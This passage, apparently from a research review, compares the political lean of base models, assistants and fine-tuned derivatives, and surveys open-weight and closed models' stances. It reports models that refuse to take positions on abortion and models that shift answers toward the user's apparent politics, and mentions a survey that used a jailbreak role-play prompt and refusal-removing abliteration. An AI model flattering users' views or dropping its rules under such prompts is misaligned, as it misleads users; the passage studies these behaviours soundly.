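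Olmo 3 is also an imperfect test of where the lean begins, because its base model was trained on some assistant-like text. The Falcon 2 result is useful because it shows a similar pattern in a model from another developer, trained on different data.

### Whether assistant training creates the lean or reveals it

These results could mean that assistant training creates the lean, or that pretraining creates it and assistant training only makes it easier to detect by teaching the model to answer questions clearly. Asking a base model to continue a text is a good way to compare these explanations, because base models are trained to continue text.

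If assistant training creates the left lean, a base model's completions should favour the left and the right about equally often across many prompts, and its pattern of views across issues need not resemble the assistant's. If the base model already has the lean, its completions should favour the left on average, and on the same issues as the assistant's. Better prompts should then also bring the base model closer to the assistant without further training.

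In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". It described the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal American Civil Liberties Union each in that organisation's own voice. The assistant gave balanced summaries. Some of the base model's completions leaned left and others right, which fits the idea that assistant training creates the lean. But some prompts invited a particular voice, and Tam did not count how many completions leaned each way, so the experiment could have missed a modest average lean in the base model.

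Tam also found that the assistant still internally represents the difference between Republican and Democratic language. When Tam strengthened an internal signal associated with attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant described them neutrally. Tam concludes that training left the model's partisan knowledge in place but disconnected it from the model's output.

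Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from forced-choice questions. That may explain some of the lean, but nine of the ten instructions used by Faulborn and colleagues allowed free text, and the assistants they tested still leaned left. Assistants do give more neutral answers than base models when they can. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built from politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% in the base model to 22.1% in the assistant for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. An assistant can therefore hedge more often than its base model and still lean further left when it does take a side.

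*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) directly supports the idea that models lean politically before they are trained as assistants. It compared the sentiment of three base models' responses about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the base models were more positive about Biden by 0.127 points, and their assistant versions by 0.184. But on questions about the negative effects of the candidates' policies, the gap was only 0.012 in the base models and 0.117 in the assistants. Speaking more warmly about one politician is also different from taking a position on policy, so these results don't show that the base models held left-wing views more generally.

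*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the assistant version of Llama 70B answered more decisively than its base model and also reversed some of its answers. Across 1,222 questions, the base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55.2%, with a standard deviation of only 9.0 points, so it was close to undecided on most of them. The assistant's average was 50.4%, with a standard deviation of 41.0 points, so many of its answers were close to certain. The base model favoured "yes" on 860 questions and the assistant on 651, so at least 209 answers changed from "yes" to "no". Some of these changes may reflect a weaker tendency to say "yes" rather than a new opinion. An Olmo base model in the same study answered "no" to every question, so its answers contain no information about its politics.

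The evidence suggests that some base models already lean weakly to the left and that assistant training makes this lean considerably stronger. The evidence for a lean before assistant training is good for Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 but weaker for base models in general, since Pythia's positions were mixed and Faulborn and colleagues found no clear lean in four others. Ceron and colleagues collected 24 times as many answers per statement as Faulborn and colleagues, so they could detect a much smaller lean.

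Supervised fine-tuning probably matters most. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that it moves a model's positions towards those in the fine-tuning data, and that later preference training with widely used datasets changes them very little. Preference training could override those positions when it used datasets deliberately built to have a large gap in values. The finding about supervised fine-tuning agrees with the Olmo 3 data, where the supervised fine-tuning set was the most one-sided. Training copies of one base model on the same instructions, with and without the political documents, would test this more directly.

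### What a centrist base model means for spread

A base model's score near the centre is not evidence of pluralism. Rozado points out that a respondent can score as a centrist either by holding moderate views or by giving left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out, and thinks the base models did the latter. Users would notice the difference, because a model with moderate views might give the same reply every time, while a model with mixed answers might argue for opposite sides on different days.

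A tester would need to sample many completions of the same prompt, and check that each expresses a coherent position, to find out how many viewpoints a base model contains. Tam's completions show that a base model can write convincingly from both sides. But the differing views came from different prompts, so they don't show how many views the model would express on abortion alone.

Assistant training may also make models more alike. On the 2022 questions in Aldahoul and colleagues' study, the three assistants all scored around −2.75. Subtracting the training shifts from those scores puts the base models at roughly +0.65 for Qwen, +0.15 for Falcon and −1.73 for Llama, a range of about 2.4 points. Some of that range could be measurement error, because the comparison covers only three models and base models answer unreliably. If the result holds more widely, the base models on the public hub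 differ more politically than the assistants built from them.

Most community derivatives start from an instruction-tuned release and inherit its lean, so they would not benefit from that variety. Abliteration doesn't undo the supervised fine-tuning that strengthened the lean. Someone who starts from the base model still has to train it to answer questions. If they use a public instruction set like Olmo 3's, which has more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, their model will probably have a similar lean.

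## How far fine-tuning moves a model's opinions

Unlike abliteration, fine-tuning adds new content, so whoever chooses the examples can push a model towards a particular view. Researchers and companies have used it to move models to the left, to the right and towards libertarianism, and to remove the Chinese government's account of events from a Chinese model. Scores on political tests also shift after training on film reviews, mathematics or the names of sports teams, though some of these shifts are probably not changes of opinion.

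### Models trained to take a side

In early 2024, Rozado made three political versions of GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on text from magazines such as *The New Yorker* and books by left-leaning writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz. RightWingGPT was trained on magazines such as *National Review* and writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and DepolarizingGPT on material from a think tank that tries to combine the views of both sides. All three training sets also included answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from the intended point of view.

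On four two-axis tests, RightWingGPT moved into right-leaning regions, LeftWingGPT into left-leaning regions, and DepolarizingGPT was closer to the centre on average. Seven other tests gave similar results. Because the eleven tests use different questions and answer formats, their agreement is good evidence that the training changed more than the models' responses to one questionnaire. Rozado thinks DepolarizingGPT's near-centre scores, unlike those of the base models, reflect truly moderate answers, but bases this partly on what DepolarizingGPT was designed to do.

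These three models also show that political variety doesn't strictly require open weights, since customers can alter a closed model if its developer sells a tuning service. But nobody else can download the result or build on it, and the developer can withdraw it at any time.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on social media posts. The right-leaning posts came from Truth Social and the left-leaning ones from Reddit. A larger Llama model selected posts that expressed the intended ideology and, for each one, wrote an instruction that the post could answer. For a second kind of training set, it wrote two opposing answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained the smaller models to prefer the one from the intended side.

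During training, Agiza and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass Test and asked them about Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders, the Republican Party and their own ideology. GPT-4 rated the answers to these open-ended questions from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Llama's ratings approached 20 after right-leaning training and moved left after left-leaning training. Its Political Compass position also moved in the intended direction. Training on raw posts, without instructions, was much less effective.

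Some sample answers express clear positions. The right-leaning Mistral called public education "a joke", while the left-leaning one called it a fundamental right. Others make little sense. When asked its ideology, the left-leaning Mistral said it was a libertarian who believed in the rule of law, and ended with the fragment "can't afford it". A Llama model trained on the posts strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, but its reason was that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy. A multiple-choice test would record that answer as an economic opinion. The models trained on pairs of answers wrote longer and more coherent arguments.

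A more recent example is Dobby, a pair of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, report that their organisation, Sentient, trained Dobby to favour personal freedom, libertarian values and cryptocurrency. This is close to what Hartford called for, a model with a slant its users have chosen. Its makers say that Dobby keeps these views even when prompted to change them. They give no stance scores from before or after the training, so their account is good evidence of their intentions but weak evidence of how Dobby would score on a political test.

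Oh and colleagues also propose a licence under which a company would lose a deposit if it retrained a community's model towards different values. If such licences became common, each new model could add a viewpoint, but other people would be less free to make derivatives with different views.

### Whether a shift carries into other languages

In Ko's study, the same model could answer differently about Taiwan in Traditional and Simplified characters. Political training in one language might similarly leave a model's answers in other languages unchanged. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested this by training Phi 3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on statements from English-language party manifestos. They trained left-leaning versions to prefer agreeing with left-wing statements and disagreeing with right-wing ones, and right-leaning versions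 to prefer the reverse. Each training set had equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements, so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

They then tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using the same 239 voting-advice statements that Ceron and colleagues put to Olmo 3. On most of the eight policy issues, the models moved in the intended direction in all five languages. After the training, Phi showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama showed only one, on the welfare state after right-wing training. Fine-tuning a model on English political examples will therefore probably also change the answers that German and Italian users get. This may not hold for Chinese, since the study covered only Western European languages with plenty of training text.

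Right-wing training had a much larger effect than left-wing. Weeber and colleagues attribute this to the models having already leaned left, which would leave less room to move left. That explanation fits Phi better than Llama, which did not lean left on average before the training.

The multiple-choice test may overstate the shift, because it used the same prompt templates as the training examples. So Weeber and colleagues also asked the models to write opinionated summaries on topics such as privatisation, and another Llama model judged which side each summary took. The right-trained models wrote the least left-leaning summaries, and the left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning ones. But almost all the models still leaned left, including those trained to the right. Right-wing training seems to have changed the models' agree-or-disagree answers more than the arguments they wrote.

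### Removing one government's account

Perplexity's R1 1776 is a different kind of political fine-tune, because the company wanted to remove a slant. Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 censored, then retrained the model on roughly 40,000 prompts on those topics. It used more than 1,000 examples in several languages to measure how often the new model evaded questions or gave sanitised answers. The company also reports that R1 1776 did as well as DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and reasoning. None of these tests measured what position the model took when it answered.

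Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the result independently in *R1dacted*. They collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored but three other models did not flag as unsafe. Of DeepSeek-R1's censored replies, 2.7% were explicit refusals and the rest were stock replies favourable to China, such as a statement that Taiwan has always been part of China. An edit that removed only refusals could have left most of these stock replies in place, much as the abliterated Qwen in Ko's study still affirmed Beijing's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave no censored replies of either kind.

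But R1 1776's answers were not always accurate. Naseh and colleagues obtained uncensored answers from the original DeepSeek-R1 and compared them with R1 1776's answers to a sample of 600 questions. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original model's answer in 58.2% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. The answer would still have passed a test that checked only for criticism of the Chinese government.

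GPT-4.1 also rated the original model's answers as closer than R1 1776's to those of o3-mini-high, a third OpenAI model, in 69.8% of pairs. Naseh and colleagues treat o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China and suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased. But the judges and the reference model all came from OpenAI, so this comparison is weak evidence of bias and may only show that R1 1776 differs from OpenAI's models.

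A model can also become more willing to answer a question yet take no position on the underlying dispute. eWeek, a technology news site, describes two models' replies to a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect NVIDIA's share price. DeepSeek-R1 made no financial prediction and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese export bans and tariffs, but its reply doesn't show what it would say about Taiwan's status.

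Compressing a model can bring back censorship that fine-tuning removed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The model refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party at full precision, but refused all ten when stored at 8 bits per parameter. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and said that it could not answer.

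A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running the compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The retraining may have made many small changes to the weights that rounding then erased, but Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their result fits the conclusion of *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that DeepSeek-R1's censorship is neither a mask over a neutral model nor a fixed part of it.

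No published test seems to have measured whether the retraining changed R1 1776's stance on unrelated subjects such as abortion or taxation. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its parent, DeepSeek-R1, with mostly Western models on 100 questions about China and 100 about American politics. DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from the others on China but not on American politics. Perplexity therefore had no unusual slant on American politics to remove, but it could have added one by accident.

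### Shifts after non-political training

Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on non-political material can move a model's political scores. They took the four small models from their prompt-wording experiment, fine-tuned copies of each on eight datasets, and repeated the Political Compass Test with every copy. The datasets formed four pairs, each with a political and a non-political version of the same task, such as summarising political news and summarising scientific papers.

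The table gives the average change in economic score for three of the four pairs, in points on the 20-point scale. It shows only the size of each change, because the paper does not say which sign means left and which means right.

| Training data | Gemma | Llama | Falcon | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Political news articles | 1.49 | 2.43 | 0.27 | 3.29 |
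| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 4.28 |
| Summaries of political news | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| General conversations | 0.69 | 2.17 | 0.43 | 3.93 |
| Political conversations | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2.19 |

Some of the smallest changes could be due to chance, but others are larger than the differences between many assistants. Mistral moved more than four points after being trained to summarise scientific papers. In the fourth pair, Llama moved 3.20 points after training on mathematics but only 0.40 after training on political questions and answers.

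Fine-tuning on non-political data produced a significant change in 26 of 32 cases across both axes, all four models and all four tasks, while political data did so in 24. These counts fit Kamal and colleagues' conclusion that political content makes no difference to whether scores shift, but the sizes of the changes are less uniform. For example, all four models moved further after political news articles than after film reviews, but they also moved further after general conversations than after political ones.

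In the table, all six copies of Llama moved in the same direction on the economic axis, and so did all six copies of Mistral. If the models had picked up opinions from the text, film reviews and political news would be unlikely to push them the same way every time, so a change in how the models answer questions is a more likely cause. For example, fine-tuning might have made their answers more random, which would pull any score towards zero, or made them favour one answer option more strongly. The experiment tested neither possibility.

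Kamal and colleagues also used only one trained copy for each combination of model and dataset. They trained extra copies on the scientific summaries with different random seeds, but they report only how these copies compare in summary quality, so it is unclear how much the political scores would differ between two copies trained on the same data.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on about 100 examples each, one to name favourite sports teams from coastal American states and the other to name teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, in line with those regions' politics.

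Each model then rated its support for nine things, such as immigration, gay marriage and the Republican Party, from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine questions, the parent model gave a single rating a probability above 95%. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability over more ratings, sometimes around a different centre. For example, the parent almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both fine-tuned models sometimes rated theirs at 1.

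The two fine-tuned models answered most questions similarly, and neither became clearly more liberal or conservative. Both supported gun rights more than the parent did, a conservative position in the United States, but they also supported abortion. The parent usually denies having personal opinions, whereas every training example stated one without hesitation. As Terry suggests, the models may have learned to express opinions in general. A third copy trained on favourite colours or foods would help show whether the sports teams mattered.

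Terry also asked the models to explain their scores. The parent almost always gave a coherent justification. The fine-tuned models sometimes did too, but they also contradicted themselves, said they had meant another number, or produced nonsense. After a score of 1 for gay marriage, one reply from the Southern model called marriage equality "a basic human right". Terry had inserted the scores into the conversation, so a model could be defending a number it would rarely have chosen. But the fine-tuned models had similar trouble explaining scores that matched the parent's usual answers, so the unlikely scores can't fully explain the poor justifications.

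### Telling a new viewpoint from noise

A derivative adds a viewpoint if it reliably takes a position that its parent does not. If its answers have only become less predictable, the derivative adds noise. Both can produce the same change on a questionnaire, but a tester can distinguish them by rewording the questions and comparing the results with what the model writes in its own words. In this invented example, a parent and two derivatives answer questions about the minimum wage:

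| Measurement | Parent | Derivative A | Derivative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of agreeing that the government should raise it | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of agreeing with a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Probability of agreeing that the government should not raise it | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Open answers that argue for raising it | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Derivative A has turned against a higher minimum wage, since it opposes one in every format. Derivative B hasn't adopted a new position. It rejects both the first statement and its opposite, changes its answer when the wording changes, and still argues for a higher minimum wage in its own words. A tester who used only that statement would conclude that both derivatives had turned against a higher minimum wage.

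Repeating one question many times is not enough. Suppose a parent always rates its support for a policy at 9 out of 9, and a noisy derivative gives the same answer half the time and a random number from 0 to 9 the rest of the time. The derivative's average is

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 6.75.

More samples would make this average more precise, but the derivative would still appear to have become more moderate. If ten such derivatives each answered once, their random answers would also create a false spread.

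Terry's two models behave partly like this example. Each gave a wider range of answers than the parent, but they differed little from each other, so together they add less variety than their most unusual answers suggest. Their explanations often did not support their scores. Terry used only one wording per question, so some of the shifts might disappear if the wording changed.

Kamal and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions. For Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning on both axes depended significantly on which instruction they used. Mistral had some of the largest shifts, but because they depended on the wording, its four-point change is weak evidence of a new economic opinion. The wording had less effect on the size of the shifts in Llama and Falcon, but the experiment did not compare any of the scores with the models' open answers.

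The models that Weeber and colleagues trained come closest to passing both checks. The shifts appeared across several wordings and five languages, and the models' summaries moved in the same direction. But most of the right-trained models' summaries still leaned left, so a tester should describe those models as less left-wing than their parent models in open text, even if their multiple-choice answers look right-wing.

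### Dolphin, Hermes and similar models

Dolphin and Hermes are popular series of general-purpose models fine-tuned to follow instructions with few refusals. No published study seems to have compared the political stance of a Dolphin or Hermes model with that of its parent. The closest evidence is Rozado's survey, which included OpenHermes 2.5, a fine-tune of Mistral 7B. Fewer than 1% of its replies were unusable, compared with 33% for GPT-4, whose replies often included a disclaimer that it had no political preferences. OpenHermes is therefore easy to test, but Rozado did not test its parent, so the survey can't show what the fine-tuning changed.

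Rozado suggests that many assistants may lean left partly because their developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers, though he doubts that this explains every model. A fine-tune trained on ChatGPT's answers could inherit the same lean even if its maker had first removed every refusal from the data.

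## Political surveys across open-weight and closed models

Most people use a model as its developer released it. Surveys of these official releases measure the political variety available without derivatives. Both open-weight models and closed assistants usually lean left, and neither group is consistently more varied than the other.

### Average positions

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 open-weight and 13 closed models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, all released between April 2023 and September 2024. The questions came from American opinion surveys and covered presidential candidates, immigration, abortion and which party handles particular issues better. The researchers asked each model every question ten times. When the ordinary prompt produced no valid answer, they used the reply to a "jailbreak" prompt, which told the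 model to play a character free of its usual rules.

They classed each answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral, and calculated

Direction = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers

Score = direction × (1 − entropy / log₂ 3).

Entropy measures how mixed the answers are. It is 0 if all the answers fall into one class and about 1.58 (log₂ 3) if they are spread evenly over the three. A model that gives 80% Democratic and 20% Republican answers has a direction of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.72, so it scores 0.33. Scores run from −1 (always Republican) to +1 (always Democratic).

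Peng and colleagues could score 41 of the models. The average was 0.23, and no model scored below −0.4. The two groups had similar distributions:

| Group | Below 0 | 0 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Closed | 27% | 45% | 27% |

Whether a model was open or closed had no statistically significant effect on its category. But the category percentages are consistent with a sample of 23 open-weight and 11 closed models, which is small enough that the comparison could detect only a large difference. Open-weight models gave valid answers 76% of the time and closed models 45%, so the closed models' scores are based on a smaller share of the questions.

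*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight and 13 closed models on three questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test. Each model took each test ten times. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, which fits the lean Rozado found in 24 earlier assistants. The exception was Command R, an open-weight model from Cohere, which scored left on economics and slightly authoritarian on the social axis.

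The paper's abstract gives the share in that quadrant as 96.3%, which would be 26 of 27 models, but the paper's table shows 25 of 26, or 96.2%. Adding the seven models from a separate test of prompt wording gives 31 of 33, or 93.9%, although two models appear in both sets.

The "libertarian" half of the label also depends on the questionnaire. On SapplyValues, a test with separate scales for authority and cultural progressivism, 21 of the 26 models scored slightly on the authoritarian side. Their social scores on the Political Compass were almost uncorrelated with their scores on that authority scale but correlated fairly strongly with their progressivism scores. "Culturally progressive" therefore describes these models better than "libertarian".

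### Spread within each group

In Peng and colleagues' survey, open-weight models had the three lowest scores: Google's Gemma 2 27B (−0.39) and Gemma 2 9B (−0.37), and Zhipu's GLM-4 9B (−0.33). The open-weight InternLM2.5 20B and the closed Claude 3 Sonnet tied for the highest score, 1.00.

The open-weight range was therefore 1.39. The closed range must lie between 1.00 and 1.33, because some closed models scored below zero but none was among the lowest three. The difference is small, given that the survey had more than twice as many open-weight models. Some of the spread also reflects how consistently a model answers. A model that always gives the Democratic answer scores 1.00, three times the score of one that gives it 80% of the time.

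Sakhawat and colleagues publish an average for every model, which makes it possible to calculate the spread within each group. All three scales below run from −10 to +10:

| Scale | Group | Average | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (Political Compass) | Closed | −4.1 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Economic (Political Compass) | Open-weight | −3.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Social (Political Compass) | Closed | −5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
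| Social (Political Compass) | Open-weight | −3.4 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Progressivism (SapplyValues) | Closed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Progressivism (SapplyValues) | Open-weight | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 |

The closed assistants differed more from one another on economics and progressivism, and the open-weight models differed more on the social axis. The social result depends on Command R, without which the open-weight standard deviation falls to 0.9, below the closed figure. The closed group's economic spread is more robust. Its standard deviation is still 1.4 without its most right-wing member, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The open-weight models varied less on economics even though they came from ten developers, while seven of the 13 closed models came from OpenAI.

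Random variation between sessions can't explain much of this. On the Political Compass, no model's scores had a standard deviation above 0.9 on either axis, so an average over ten sessions should be accurate to about 0.3 points.

Sakhawat and colleagues report that closed models were more progressive on average than open-weight models, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. That figure greatly overstates the certainty because the analysis counted repeated sessions with the same model as independent observations. With one observation per model, the p-value is about 0.01. The difference is probably real, but the evidence comes from only 26 models.

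Grok accounts for most of the closed group's spread in another test. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had eight models act out 20 situations, such as a dispute over police cameras, in four stages of rising pressure. Three AI judges rated the values each model expressed, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The four open-weight models averaged between 25.7 and 38.6. Among the closed models, GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged between 24.8 and 29.1, while Grok averaged −7.8. Users could therefore find a clear alternative to the usual left lean only among the closed assistants.

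### Votes on parliamentary motions

Parliamentary records provide far more questions than a questionnaire. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They showed the models only the action each motion proposed, without the arguments for it.

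To place language models and parties on one map, the study used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on an economic axis and an axis from liberal to traditional values. The study fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes.

In all three countries, the language models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing and far-right ones, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Their positions on the map were more moderate. In the Netherlands, they scored roughly 4 to 6 on the economic axis, around the middle of a ten-point scale, and about 5 to 6 on the cultural axis, well away from the progressive parties whose votes they often matched.

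Two models built for particular languages, NorskGPT for Norwegian and Aguila-7B for Spanish, followed the same pattern as the general-purpose models, so local-language training evidently did not give them distinct national political leanings. They behaved less predictably when the prompt named a party as the motion's sponsor. NorskGPT became more supportive of motions attributed to Norway's Socialist Left Party, but less supportive of those attributed to the far-left Red Party or the Conservatives.

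Only two of the models were closed, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which is too few to measure how much closed models differ from each other. The small open-weight models were more scattered on the map, but they were also less certain of their votes. The GPT models usually gave their chosen vote a probability close to 1, whereas Llama 2 7B was often nearly undecided, so some of the open-weight scatter probably reflects indecision. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, would also raise a model's agreement with the parties that support the most motions, and the agreement figures do not correct for it.

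Size may explain some of the differences among open-weight models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave several of them the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool, and measured how far each leaned from the centre of the German parliament towards its leftmost party. All leaned left, by an average of 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. Less consistent answers from the smaller models could also produce this trend. Peng and colleagues found no such effect.

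### Grok and the Chinese models

Grok's position changes with the test. In Sakhawat and colleagues' survey of 26 models, Grok 4 scored just left of centre on the Political Compass economic axis (−0.4) and strongly libertarian on the social axis (−5.8). It was the only model to score right of centre on economics in SapplyValues (+1.5) and the only one on the market side of 8values (47.8% for equality).

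Grok 4.1's average score of −7.8 in *PoliticsBench* is not statistically distinguishable from zero, because its scores varied widely between situations. The paper also gives two other overall figures for Grok, −17.8 and −22.7. The judges scored a deliberately balanced sample answer at +15.5, so zero isn't the neutral point on this scale. Measured against that sample instead of zero, Grok is further right and the other models are less left-wing.

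Grok's answers to individual situations help explain why the tests disagree. It opposed a $25 minimum wage and a carbon tax, and it scored far lower than the other models on egalitarianism. It also resisted police surveillance and scored low on deference to authority. A model whose answers favour markets and limits on state power will look right-wing on a test with many economic questions and libertarian on one about civil liberties. Other models shared some of Grok's positions. Claude also opposed the $25 minimum wage, and all eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk.

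Chinese models answer most Western political questions much as other models do. All five Chinese models in Sakhawat and colleagues' main survey, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Meituan and MiniMax, scored in the libertarian-left quadrant. Peng and colleagues found no significant link between a model's region and its partisan score on American issues.

The researchers did find differences on subjects that divide the American parties less. Models from China and the Middle East were more likely than American models to fall into a group that expressed little concern about climate change and foreign policy. This evidence is weaker because they sorted only 34 models into four groups, one with just five members. The clearest differences between Chinese and Western models are still on subjects the Chinese government restricts, such as Taiwan and Tiananmen.

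### Who gets an answer about abortion

A survey average can hide large differences in whether models take a position. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, studied this in 7,500 scripted conversations with three closed and three open-weight models. In most conversations, the simulated user first revealed a view through small talk. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the models' positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

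Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the model gave no view of its own, even when it described both sides at length. This definition is much broader than an explicit "I can't answer that". The last column shows how the average position varied with the user's apparent politics:

| Model | Access | Refusals on abortion | Average position, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
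| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 92% | Too few answers for most users |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Open-weight | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 100% | No answers |

Whether a model was open-weight or closed was a poor predictor of how it handled the question. The model most willing to take a position was closed, and the one that never took a position was open-weight.

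When the user revealed nothing beforehand, GPT-5.5 refused to take a position on abortion 2% of the time, while the other five models refused 98% to 100% of the time. GPT-5.5's default position was moderately in favour of legality, at 6.8. A forced-choice questionnaire would not have shown this difference in refusal rates.

The models that answered also adjusted their answers to the user's politics. GPT gave strongly liberal users a clearly pro-choice answer and strongly conservative users a compromise. DeepSeek's average position moved across almost the whole scale. Claude took a position on 35% of questions from strongly conservative users but only 3% of those from everyone else. For every model except GPT, the position figures are based on a minority of replies, so they are less certain than the refusal rates.

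The same model can keep its position, avoid taking one or agree with the user, depending on the subject. All six models adjusted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, four of the six gave nearly everyone the scientific consensus. Grok's average score fell from 9.6 out of 10 with no user information to 6.8 with strong sceptics, and Gemma avoided taking a position with sceptics about half the time. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek usually answered and moved towards the user's view, whereas Claude refused 96% of the time and Grok favoured Spanish unity.

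### Defaults and positions on request

A model's default position can also differ greatly from what it will write when asked for another view. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured both in 27 models. They borrowed the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. Each model wrote a short essay on every statement of the Political Compass Test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. The models then repeated the task in eight extreme roles, such as an economically right-wing authoritarian. The researchers reported the area marked out by the resulting positions as a percentage of the whole compass.

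| Model | Access | Default, economic | Default, social | Area on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 | Open-weight | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 | Open-weight | −3.6 | −3.0 | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash covered the largest area across roles and had one of the more left-wing default positions. DeepSeek-R1's default was near the centre, and its position hardly changed in any role. Measuring only defaults would make DeepSeek-R1 look like the more moderate model, but would not show how narrow its range was.

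The closed assistants generally covered a larger area, with a median of 47% for the 12 closed models and 18% for the 12 open-weight ones. These figures leave out Cohere's three models, some versions of which have published weights. The difference is not enough to show that publishing the weights narrows a model's range, because the open-weight list included old or small models, such as Llama 2 at 1.7%, that may have lacked the skill to sustain a role. The researchers describe the limits as what a model is "unwilling or unable" to express.

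Role-play widens the range of views models can express, but unevenly. Even among the more flexible models, most wrote convincingly from extreme left-libertarian positions but not from authoritarian positions or ones that combined free markets with social liberalism.

The default scores also depend on the method. GPT-4o's economic score was −0.4 when it wrote essays and −2.8 in Sakhawat and colleagues' survey, where it had to choose one of four replies.

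### Questionnaires and ordinary use

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then graded the written answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

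On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, respectively. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

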